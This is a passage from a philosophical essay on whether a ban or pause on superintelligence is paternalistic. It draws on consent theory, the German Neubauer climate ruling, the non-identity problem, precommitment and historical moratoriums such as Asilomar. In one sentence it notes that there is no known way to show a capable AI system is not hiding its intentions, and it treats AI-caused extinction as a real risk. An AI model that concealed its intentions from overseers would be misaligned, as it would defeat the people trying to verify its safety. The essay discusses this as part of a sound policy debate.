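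When Bostrom posted the paper online, readers argued that hardly anybody would accept the bargain that kills 97 percent of people for certain. They added that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is worse, since the 3 percent who survive the first bargain, about 240 million people, could rebuild. Bostrom replied that his simple model measures life expectancy and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also said that a lottery that kills some people and makes others live for centuries is unequal in a way that a shared fate is not. This distinction is reasonable, but it requires people to judge the gamble by something besides life expectancy, and the survival of humanity is then an obvious candidate.

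Another reader complained that Bostrom neglects other ways to live longer. Bostrom accepts that if doctors found an effective anti-ageing treatment without superintelligence, it might make sense to delay the launch for up to fifty years. But he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail.

These objections don't make the gamble foolish for an 80-year-old choosing only for herself. Bostrom is right that delay harms people, and people who favour a ban sometimes write as if we would be safe without superintelligence. But the 80-year-old can't take the gamble without making everyone else take it too.

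### Giving people what they would refuse

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply published soon after Bostrom's paper, Häggström suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects that nobody would answer 95 percent, or 20, or even 1, and that most would think the question was mad. A defender of the calculation might say that these people are confused about their real preferences, so developers can go ahead without disrespecting them. Häggström calls this "a kind of paternalism". He doesn't oppose every kind, but he opposes one that offers people long lives at a high risk of killing them all.

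The charge fits Grill's account of paternalism. A developer who exposed unwilling people to a large chance of death so that they could live for 1,400 years would be interfering with them for their own good, just as the surgeon would. The accusation of wanting to run other people's lives, usually made against supporters of a ban, applies more clearly here to the developer. A developer who went ahead only for profit or glory would not be a paternalist, but few people would judge him more favorably for that.

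The charge does not quite fit Bostrom, since he recommends no policy and doesn't propose to ignore anyone's refusal. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent in the paper. Häggström's own claim about the average person is a guess, and people may answer badly when they try to imagine a thousand-year life. Still, a hospital study that Bostrom cites for another purpose provides some evidence that it's better to ask people than to guess for them. More than two-thirds of patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance.

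A similar problem arises when the decision-maker is also taking the risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Damon Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should. An ageing head of government or company could want an AGI launch that was right for him but wrong for almost everybody under 40, so his willingness to share the danger is not evidence that he has judged it fairly.

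### What would count as consent

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. Häggström draws on the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why this is hard to extend to large projects. If everybody affected had a veto, one objector could stop a railway or a power station, and the technical progress that has made people richer would end, but without vetoes such projects would go ahead without the consent of some of the people they affected. Häggström therefore gives up the medical standard and asks for democratic consent. In 2025 he wanted elections with campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who were well informed about it, and in 2026 he asked for the agreement of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

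That is a demanding standard, and much better than asking nobody, but it isn't the consent in Mill's definition. A majority can't accept a risk of death on behalf of people who refuse it, for the reasons Grill gives against the willing majority view. A vote in favour of building superintelligence would be a fairer way to decide, but other people would still be imposing the risk on the minority. A vote for a ban would also bind a minority, some of whom might die without treatments that a superintelligence could have found. But a ban would leave them with the illness they already had, whereas a launch would expose healthy people to a new danger. Many people think that creating a danger is harder to justify than failing to remove one, though the distinction may not comfort someone who is dying.

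The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who object to imposing any risk on others are hypocrites, since anyone who drives to work may run somebody over and anyone who chats with a friend may pass on the flu. He says the argument must therefore be about how much risk is too much, which is a question of numbers. He is right that a rule against imposing any risk would forbid ordinary life. Häggström also concedes this, noting that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe.

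But the risks of driving differ from the risk of extinction in more than size. Drivers impose risks on one another under rules that voters can change, most people gain from the arrangement, and after each crash millions of people remain who can improve the rules. Even a small chance of extinction also means a large number of expected deaths. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, although he doubts whether such multiplication is reliable when the probability is tiny and the loss is vast.

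The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed calling the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2 percent. He reasoned that other dangers threaten humanity too and that AI might remove some of them. Häggström points out that people could misuse such a figure by applying it to each new AI model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49 percent, compared with the 98 percent chance of survival that a person accepts by agreeing to a 2 percent risk once.

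Consent also requires that people not be deceived about the risk. Nobody knows how large it is. Häggström thinks it is well into double-digit percentages, and he reports that Dario Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent in 2023. People can still consent to an unknown risk, as a patient can when she agrees to a new operation after her surgeon admits that its dangers are unknown. But a developer who told the public that a system was safe while privately putting the risk at 10 percent would not have their consent, however many voted yes.

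### If everybody agreed

Children cannot consent to a risk of extinction, so a population could accept one unanimously only if it had stopped having children at least 18 years earlier. Philosophers still imagine such agreement because it lets them ask whether extinction would be wrong even if it had no unwilling victims.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that there might be nothing wrong with human extinction. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Objections must come from individuals and concern the principle's effects on them. She examines four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological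 trauma. She accepts only the last two. People who never exist cannot object, and the end of civilisation does not by itself injure any particular person, though someone may suffer greatly from expecting it.

On this account, a risk that every living person freely accepted would wrong nobody, since each would have given up the complaint about their own death and distress. But one unwilling person who faces a serious chance of death has a strong objection, and other people's hopes for a longer life don't cancel it simply because many people share them. Contractualists disagree about how to weigh very small risks, so Finneron-Burns's view would not necessarily forbid every launch that somebody opposed.

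Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, report that the philosopher Johann Frick also denies that extinction is wrong because it prevents future lives, and they defend the claims of possible people against both him and Finneron-Burns. Frick still thinks there is a moral reason to keep humanity going, because he holds that humanity is valuable in itself and that the right response to something valuable is to sustain it. Similarly, a person who loves a language may want people to keep speaking it for centuries without believing that every additional speaker makes the world better. The strength of such a reason depends partly on how good the human future would be. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen calls this, in its full generality, "an impossibly grand question".

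The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what living people care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that a disaster will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, yet he expects that most would be horrified and that much of what they do would start to seem pointless. A cancer researcher whose cure is decades away would have little reason to continue. Scheffler also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last, so people who value music or friendship have an interest in others making music and friends after they die.

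Scheffler's reasons belong to the living, who can weigh them against 1,400 years of life and decide to take the risk. But someone who accepted the gamble without noticing how much of her life depended on other people's future would have made a poorly informed choice, and a soft paternalist could ask her to think again. Frick's reason doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so unanimous consent can't remove it. If a law stopped a willing population from gambling with its existence because humanity is valuable, it would not be paternalistic, since it would not aim at the people's own good. It would not protect a victim either, so Mill's principle gives it no support. Feinberg generally denied that evils of this kind, which wrong nobody in particular, could justify criminal punishment.

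### Choosing to be the last generation

People could also end the species without anybody dying early. Magnus Vinding (2022) imagines a world in which everyone strongly prefers not to have children. Nobody suffers as a result, because robots that feel nothing care for the old, and everyone is at peace with humanity's end. He then imagines a button that would force these people to have children, who would found a huge and happy population.

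Vinding presents this as a dilemma for anyone who thinks that creating happy lives is morally very important. Pressing the button would force a whole generation to reproduce against its will and, in a harsher version of the story, also make everyone endure intense suffering for a significant part of their lives. Refusing to press it would seem to imply that countless happy generations matter less than the wishes of a single one.

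The story is persuasive against pressing the button, but it doesn't show that the future lives matter little. Nobody may take a kidney from an unwilling donor to save a stranger, even though the stranger's life matters. People can think humanity's end would be a great loss and still think forced reproduction is an unacceptable way to prevent it. A ban on superintelligence would restrict people much less than pressing the button would, because it would forbid them to build something but leave their bodies and families alone. A person who would never press the button could therefore consistently support the ban.

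The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which people die out, from being extinct, the state afterwards. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that only the process can be bad. On that view Vinding's people do nothing wrong, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would cause the worst catastrophe possible, with terror and grief that no smaller disaster would bring. Other philosophers think that being extinct is a further loss. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought that the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second. A third group, including David Benatar, thinks that it would be better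 if humanity no longer existed, though Benatar accepts only voluntary ways of getting there.

All these views count against an unwilling death, so their disagreement matters only where people have agreed. How they came to agree also matters. Torres considers a superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children. If it used sound arguments, people who think that only the process of going extinct can be bad would have no objection. If it manipulated everyone instead, they would have been deceived and would not have agreed freely. The birth rate would fall in both cases, so it would not show which had happened.

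People who accept a risk of human extinction might also be agreeing to different things. In her later paper *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers use the word in many ways, with no clear agreement on its meaning. Bostrom has elsewhere defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include an AI. By that definition, a superintelligence could replace every human being without causing human extinction. Someone who voted to accept a 5 percent risk of extinction, expecting a 95 percent chance that her grandchildren would live, could find that the 95 percent included outcomes with no people.

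## Future generations and a German climate judgment

Even if every adult alive agreed to risk human extinction, the people who might have been born later would have had no say. If they count as "others" in Mill's sense, a society that risks its own survival also risks harming third parties, and a law against taking that risk would not be paternalistic. Judges have faced a milder version of this problem in climate cases, because carbon dioxide emitted now will warm the planet for people who can't yet vote or don't yet exist.

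### A carbon budget almost spent by 2030

In December 2019 the German parliament passed a Climate Change Act that required greenhouse gas emissions to fall to at least 55 percent below their 1990 level by 2030. It limited each sector's emissions for every year until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025. Those who challenged the Act in the Federal Constitutional Court included German children, residents of the coast and islands, and fifteen people from Bangladesh and Nepal. Lawyers usually call the case *Neubauer*, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants.

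The Federal Constitutional Court's reasoning, published in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), relies on a carbon budget. Carbon dioxide mostly stays in the air once emitted, and warming rises roughly in line with the total, so each temperature limit corresponds to a fixed amount that the world can still emit. The government's environmental advisers chose a limit of 1.75 degrees, gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 percent of world population, and calculated that it could emit 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The Act allowed a little over 6 billion tonnes by 2030, which would leave less than 1 billion, although Germany could still be emitting 45 percent as much greenhouse gas as in 1990.

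The carbon budget was too uncertain for the judges to conclude that the emission limits were too loose. One source of error alone could shift the global budget by 400 billion tonnes either way, nearly as much as the entire budget for 1.5 degrees. The judges also rejected the claim that the state had failed to protect life and health, partly because Germany could adapt to some of the warming.

The complainants won on the ground of freedom instead. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the climate, so emissions must eventually stop, and almost everything people do causes emissions. The more of the budget Germany used before 2030, the less time it would have to develop alternatives, and the harsher the later restrictions would have to be. For example, a ban on petrol cars restricts people little once clean transport exists and a great deal if it doesn't. The judges therefore held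 that the 2019 Act already affected people's freedom after 2030. They said one generation may not use up much of the budget with little effort if that leaves the next with drastic cuts.

The court left the limits up to 2030 in force and gave parliament until the end of 2022 to plan the later reductions properly. Parliament responded within months by raising the 2030 target to 65 percent. A later government reversed parts of the amended law, and International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens have sued again.

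Early limits of this kind protect young people from older voters' choices, and that protection is not paternalistic. But some young people would rather drive now and accept stricter limits in 2040. A limit meant to preserve their own later freedom is paternalistic toward them.

The argument from freedom might also apply to AI. If companies build dangerous systems under loose rules, a government could later feel obliged to search private computers for copies. Early limits on a few companies might prevent this, so someone who cared only about liberty could prefer them. But the German judges could rely on a constitutional duty that made later restrictions certain, and on an estimate of how much Germany could still emit. Nothing comparable exists for AI, so the argument for early AI limits depends on a guess about what future governments will do.

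### What judges have said about the unborn

The Federal Constitutional Court stressed that the German complainants were defending their own rights, not those of unborn people or future generations, "neither of whom enjoy subjective fundamental rights", meaning rights that a person can take to court. The state still has a duty to protect future generations, but that duty gives them no such rights. The judges explained that the constitution includes it because elections encourage politicians to think short term and future generations have "no voice of their own in shaping the current political agenda".

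So a ten-year-old could sue over her freedom in 2040, but nobody could sue on behalf of her future grandchildren. The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal, who were the most exposed to the warming itself, could not use the winning argument about freedom either, because German restrictions would never apply to them. The judges left open whether Germany owed them any protection.

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do to protect the climate "for present and future generations". The judges gave their non-binding advisory opinion in July 2025. They called present generations "trustees of humanity", who should pass on dignified living conditions, and said that states must give due regard to future generations' interests when they carry out their climate obligations. But the judges treated fairness between generations only as a guide to interpreting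 existing rules.

Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, criticises the International Court of Justice for avoiding the question of whether states owe future generations anything. He worries that a government could comply by saying it had considered them, without changing anything. Only the court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, wrote that states owe their climate duties to future generations too. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further the same month and saw "an emerging trend" towards recognising future generations as rights holders, though it left unclear whether anyone could sue on their behalf.

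International law also has a rule, similar to Mill's, that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to injure others. *Due regard for future generations* argues that this rule requires states to consider future people's interests and address them in proportion to what is at stake. If that is right, the "others" whom the rule protects include future people. Comparing the state to a trustee supports the same conclusion, since a trustee who gambles away an estate wrongs the heirs even if he also loses his own money. But the comparison assumes that there will be heirs, and a policy can affect whether future people exist and who they are.

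### People who owe their lives to a policy

Suppose a country can either keep burning cheap coal or switch to more expensive clean power. It chooses coal, which makes people richer for a century and then leaves the country hot and poor. Ana, who lives there in 2225, is often ill from the heat but glad to be alive. It seems obvious that the coal policy harmed her.

But over two centuries the policy also affected where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. A child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm, and is a different person. If the country had chosen clean power, Ana's great-grandparents would probably never have met, and different people would be alive in 2225. So neither Ana nor anyone she knows can say that clean power would have made them better off.

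The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked how many of us would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. If harming someone means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the coal policy harms nobody in 2225, and Mill's principle gives no reason to stop it.

Parfit thought that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived. That makes the coal policy objectionable even if no particular person is its victim. Other philosophers say that an act harms a person if it puts her in a bad condition, such as illness, whether or not she would otherwise have existed. Suppose that the country buried toxic waste, which leaks in 2225 and gives Ana cancer. The decision to bury it may also have affected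 who was born, but it would be strange to tell Ana that nobody had harmed her. This definition of harm seems better, and it lets Mill's rule cover Ana.

The German complainants avoided the problem because they were already alive when parliament passed the Act, so nobody could argue that they owed their existence to it.

### Victims who never exist

Ana exists and can complain, but if an AI system killed everyone in 2060, nobody would be alive in 2225 to be worse off or in a bad condition. Finneron-Burns argues that people who are never born have no complaint, because wronging someone means ignoring their interests, and a person who never exists bears no burden that we could have ignored.

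Beard and Kaczmarek reply that interests include benefits as well as burdens. They use a distinction from Parfit's last paper, published posthumously in 2017, in which existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* her than never existing. When people choose between an outcome in which she has a happy life and one in which she is never born, only the first contains something good for her. Choosing the second therefore fails to benefit her, and they think she may have a claim against that choice. They don't claim that never existing is a bad condition, like a life with nothing good in it. If it were, every possible person could object to any moral principle that prevented their birth, and since almost every principle affects who is born, almost all of them could be rejected.

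Beard and Kaczmarek support this with the opposite case. Suppose a couple could have a child whose whole life would be agony. Most people think having her would be wrong for her own sake, although her complaint would be about being brought into existence. So a complaint can't be invalid just because it concerns existence. The comparison is fair, but the suffering child would be there to make her complaint, whereas the happy child who is never born would not. They answer that the happy child's interests in the outcome where she does exist are enough. They admit that this won't force anyone who disagrees to change their mind.

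Their view might seem to imply that a couple who use contraception wrong all the children they could have had. Beard and Kaczmarek can reply that the claims of possible people are of a different kind and may weigh less than those of people who exist. The couple also only decline to give a benefit themselves, whereas a developer whose system kills everyone stops all other parents from giving it.

Frick doubts that adding happy people makes the world better. Part of his evidence comes from the philosopher John Broome, who noted that governments planning safer roads count the lives they will save but not those people's descendants. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that planners ignore the descendants because they know almost nothing about these future people's lives. The two add that people do count the benefits of genetic screening to children not yet born. This example is weaker, since most parents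 who use screening intend to have a child anyway. It shows that people care how future lives go, which Frick could accept without caring how many lives there are.

Even if possible people have claims, Mill's principle may not protect them, because it is mainly about harm, and preventing someone's existence withholds a benefit from her. Mill did let the state compel a few acts that benefit others, such as giving evidence in court, but a duty to make sure that people exist would go much further.

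### Worse without a victim

Philosophers can also judge extinction bad without claiming that it wrongs anyone. Mogensen surveys theories of population ethics, which compare outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. He asks which outcome is better and sets aside what anyone must do.

Suppose a score of zero means a life barely worth living, and everyone so far has scored 5. If humanity survives, another 100 billion people will live, each scoring 2. Simple versions of several theories then have these implications.

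| Theory | What counts | Is survival better? |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of everyone's well-being | Yes, by 200 billion points |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, with the level at 3 | How far each life is above or below 3 | No, worse by 100 billion points |
| Average utilitarianism | The average over all lives | No, the average falls |
| Procreation asymmetry | Bad new lives count against an outcome, but good ones don't count for it | Neither better nor worse |
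| Negative utilitarianism | Only suffering | No, if these lives contain any |
| Perfectionism | Achievements such as knowledge and art | Depends on what people achieve |
| Conservatism | Keeping valuable things in existence | Yes, if humanity is valuable |

If the 100 billion people scored 8 instead of 2, the total, critical-level and average theories would all favour survival. So the verdict depends on both the theory and how good the future would be. It also depends on whether animals count. Mogensen includes them, and he cites the philosopher Todd May's argument that humans torment so many animals that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable.

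Like Frick's reason for keeping humanity going, these theories can count strongly against extinction without turning it into harm to a third party.

### Three views of a ban

Whether a ban on a risk to the whole species protects third parties depends on which future people count.

If possible people count as much as the living, a ban would protect an enormous number of third parties, and the risk would not be the living's own business even if they all agreed to take it. If 100 million people were born every year for the next 10,000 years, that would be a trillion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save a billion of those lives on average, compared with eight million of the people alive now. But numbers this large could justify almost any restriction, including pressure on people to have children. Mill objected to the Alliance secretary's "social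 rights" because they set no limit on interference, and he would surely have objected to this argument too. Giving possible people less weight, as Beard and Kaczmarek allow, reduces the problem, but nobody knows how much less weight to give them.

Others count future people only if they will actually exist. On that view, a ban protects some third parties who are not yet born. If a system launched in 2060 would kill everyone, its victims would include everybody born between now and then, none of whom can consent today. People who would have been born after 2060 would not count. Oddly, a disaster that left a few million sick survivors, whose descendants were also sick, could then harm more future people than one that killed everybody. Bostrom's person-affecting view is stricter and leaves out anyone whose existence depends on our choice. Given the non-identity problem, that is nearly everyone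 born more than a few decades from now, which helps explain why his life-expectancy model counts only people alive today.

If future people don't count at all, a ban protects only the living, but that doesn't make it paternalistic as long as some of them refuse the risk. The view that future people don't count is hard to accept, since it implies that people who bury leaking waste do nothing wrong to Ana.

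On every one of these views, a ban on superintelligence proposed in 2026 would protect third parties if the danger is real, because billions of living people have not agreed to the risk. Future people would determine whether the ban protects third parties only if everyone alive agreed to the risk. Until then, they affect how much a ban is worth and how heavy a burden it may impose.

### What a ban withholds

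A ban could also deprive future people of cures and wealth that a safe superintelligence would bring, and giving possible people full weight means counting that loss too. In 2003 Bostrom argued that each year of delay in settling space would lose a vast number of worthwhile lives. But he calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because extinction would lose the whole future rather than a small part of it. That reasoning supports a very long pause. It doesn't support a permanent ban if developers could eventually make the technology safe, since the ban might then keep the future much smaller or poorer than it could have been.

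The non-identity problem weakens some complaints against a ban, as it does some complaints against polluters. Suppose governments ban superintelligence in 2030, and a woman born in 2090 has a disease that a superintelligence could have cured. Without the ban, other people would have been born in her place, so she can't say that it made her worse off. The ban also didn't cause her disease in the way that the buried waste caused Ana's cancer. Her complaint against the lawmakers of 2030 is therefore weak. But a parliament that keeps the ban in 2120, when she is ill and could still be cured, is withholding the cure from an existing person. She has the same complaint against that parliament as a patient alive today would have against the lawmakers who started the ban.

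## Moratoriums as self-binding

People who pass a new ban can say that they are restricting themselves, whereas a parliament that keeps an old ban in force restricts people who never chose it. Philosophers use the word precommitment for deliberately restricting one's own later choices. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him when he begs for release. The crew overrule Ulysses for his own good, but on his orders, so it would be odd to call them paternalists. If a moratorium (a pause that a group agrees on or a government orders) works in the same way, the usual objections to paternalism don't apply to it.

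### One sailor and a whole society

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster built a theory on the story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In it, a person binds himself by making one decision now so that he is more likely to make another later. The first decision must not simply add to his options. It must start some process in the outside world, and it must be easier to make than the later temptation would be to resist. It must also be an act rather than an omission. A smoker who sets off on a long mountain walk without cigarettes has bound himself. One who forgets his cigarettes at home hasn't, because he didn't mean to leave them, and neither has one who only resolves to stop, because nothing outside his own head holds him to it. Telling his friends would count, because although he could still smoke, he would face their sarcastic remarks.

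Elster suggested in passing that an electorate might bind itself too, for instance by voting only every few years so that it can't act on each impulse. The comparison between laws and Ulysses' ropes is much older. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes the Dutch philosopher Spinoza, who thought kings followed Ulysses' example when they told their judges to ignore royal commands that broke established law. Spinoza's case is simple because the king who gives the order is the same man who may later want to break it.

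By 2000 Elster had come to doubt that societies bind themselves as individuals do. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000) he credits his friend Jens Arup Seip, a Norwegian historian, who had objected to the earlier book that political actors only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He noted that Ulysses restrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in the rowers' ears. Elster also argued that a person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest, but no group in a society has a built-in claim to speak for everyone. He added that a society has almost nobody outside itself to enforce its commitments. The International Monetary Fund can make it expensive for a government to break a commitment, but can't make it impossible.

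The American legal scholar Stephen Holmes had defended the comparison in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He argued that a crowd can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide, and would never finish if anyone could reopen the voting rules at every vote. Rules that are hard to change therefore give later generations the power to act together, much as grammar lets people speak. This is a good reason to fix the procedure for deciding about AI in advance, but it doesn't justify fixing the outcome.

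The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whose best-known work on the subject is *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), made a similar complaint about Holmes. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis 2009) sets out Waldron's two main objections. The first is that Ulysses is one man who is sane before the song and deranged during it, while citizens constantly disagree in good faith. When a later majority wants to undo an earlier decision, opinion has shifted, and there is no reason to call the earlier opinion the society's real one. The second is that Ulysses' crew carry out an exact order, whereas judges applying a constitution must use their own judgement. Waldron grants that whole societies sometimes panic, but he thinks that panics pass quickly and that a delaying procedure could deal with them.

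A six-month pause is a delaying procedure, so Waldron's objections are much weaker against it than against a ban that a majority can't lift. In reply to Waldron, the Hungarian philosopher Kis accepts that citizens can disagree without being deranged, but argues that they still have reason to commit themselves to whichever procedure is most likely to reach good decisions. He adds that Waldron's objections would rule out elected parliaments too, because members of parliament disagree with many voters and use their own judgement.

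In *Ulysses Unbound*, a lecture on the politics of self-binding, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can tell easily, because he gave them orders in advance and everybody agrees that drowning is bad. Supporters of an AI pause tend to think the Sirens' song is commercial excitement, while opponents think it is fear, and each side believes it is the one thinking clearly.

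### Nineteen years

Even a unanimous decision today would bind people who weren't there to vote. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in September 1789, where he claimed that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they have a right to use and enjoy it without owning it. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every law and constitution expires after that time, because the majority that made it is gone.

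Jefferson expected the objection that the next generation can simply repeal laws it dislikes. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct every bill, so people can control a law that lapses more easily than one they have to repeal. Supporters of Prohibition counted on such obstacles, and put their ban in the Constitution because it would be so hard to repeal.

Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He pointed out that some debts, such as those a country takes on to repel an invasion, benefit people who aren't yet born. He also argued that having laws expire regularly would unsettle property and encourage factions, and that a government that had to be renewed by a fixed date might not be renewed in time. He thought it safer to assume that people consent to the laws they inherit unless they object. But he liked Jefferson's principle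 as a curb on generations that burden their successors without good reason.

Jefferson's argument suggests that a ban on superintelligence should lapse unless voters renew it. People live longer now, so his method would probably give a term of more than thirty years. Madison's argument suggests that such a ban might resemble a war debt, which is worth passing on because of what it prevented. Madison's worry about fixed dates also applies, since developers who knew when a ban would end could stockpile chips and rush to be first. Jefferson's premise limits developers as well as lawmakers, because someone with a usufruct, like a trustee, has to hand the property on in good condition.

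### The scientists who stopped

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He gave up the experiment because colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread, but his decision did not bind anyone else. Time's *Doomsday* reports that other scientists soon asked for the plasmids (small rings of DNA) they needed to attempt the same thing, and that Berg was "really shocked". In April 1974 a committee he led agreed to ask everyone to stop.

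The committee's letter appeared in the journal *Science* that July. In it, the committee asked scientists to postpone two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that used DNA from animal tumour viruses. The pause was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. No law required scientists to comply. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all complied, in the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

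In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California. According to their published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), a central question was whether to end the pause. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold.

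This pause comes close to real self-binding, because the people who called for it wanted to do the experiments themselves. But they also asked thousands of colleagues who had not signed to stop, so Seip's remark is partly true even here. The pause lasted only months, partly because biologists could meet the condition for ending it through their own scientific work. The scientists alone decided that they had met it, although an escaped microbe would have endangered everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they had made public policy in private.

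In June 1976 residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a local newspaper that Harvard University planned a special laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who often clashed with Harvard, held a public hearing. He wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*, a history of the dispute. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed the two strictest levels of containment. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

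The council also set up a review board of residents, which included a doctor, a nurse and a structural engineer. In a City of Cambridge (1976) letter, the city manager explained that he had rejected a proposal for a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral members because it would set the members against each other. The board questioned experts for months, then recommended that the research go ahead under the national guidelines with some extra rules of its own. The Cambridge City Council ordinance of February 1977 adopted these recommendations, including a requirement that each institution write a manual of its procedures. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that the vote was unanimous and that even Vellucci, who had lost his fight for a ban, supported the ordinance.

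The Cambridge council restricted Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to protect people living nearby. This was an application of the harm principle rather than precommitment, since no councillor was planning to splice genes. But the councillors did bind themselves in one respect, by choosing to wait for a report from people who had no stake in the answer when they could have settled the matter at a crowded, angry meeting in July. Kis defends this kind of commitment, which is to a better procedure rather than to a particular result. Waiting also made the outcome easier to accept, since the council had split 5 to 4 over the pause but agreed on how to end it.

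### Three months in Germany

Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011 also began with a three-month limit, and opponents of an AI pause cite it as a warning. In 2002 a centre-left government passed a law to phase out nuclear power. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition, which power companies had lobbied hard, extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. The Fukushima disaster began in Japan on 11 March 2011. Within days Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and state governments ordered the oldest reactors to shut down.

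Engineers spent the three months checking the plants and found them better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima had been. Merkel also appointed an ethics commission that included bishops, scientists and a chemical company's chief executive. It recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and to close the others by the end of 2022. The last three shut down in April 2023.

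The federal and state governments imposed the moratorium on the power companies and decided how it would end. One company, RWE, sued, and the courts later ruled that the order to close its Biblis plant had been unlawful. The moratorium had an end date but no stated test that a reactor could pass to restart, so the engineers' findings didn't oblige anyone to switch the reactors back on.

It is hard to say whether Germany's moratorium was an act of self-control like Ulysses's or a lapse in it. Ulysses gave his orders while he was calm, whereas Merkel gave hers in the week of a disaster, with an important state election less than two weeks away, which suggests a lapse. But the phase-out of 2002 was a considered decision that many Germans still supported in 2010, so the extension could equally be the lapse and the moratorium a return to the plan. The June vote was large and later governments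 kept to the decision for over a decade, which suggests more than a passing panic. The case is also weaker as a warning that pauses become permanent, because this one did so partly by reviving an existing plan for a permanent phase-out.

Still, nobody who proposes a short pause can promise that it will stay short. An AI pause might be especially hard to lift. Computer chips would probably keep improving during the pause, so developers could make several years' progress at once when it ended, and governments might be afraid to let them. A pause can also drag on if the condition for lifting it is hard to meet. Berg's colleagues had to show that a microbe couldn't survive outside a laboratory, but nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable AI system isn't hiding its intentions. The campaigners' 2025 statement makes scientific consensus on safety one condition for ending a prohibition,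 and that consensus might take decades to reach.

### The laboratories' promises

An AI company that promises to stop development is at least restraining itself. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. The company's board could amend the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic had created to protect its public mission. The promise was therefore more like a smoker telling his friends he will quit than like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, because breaking it would be embarrassing but nobody could prevent it.

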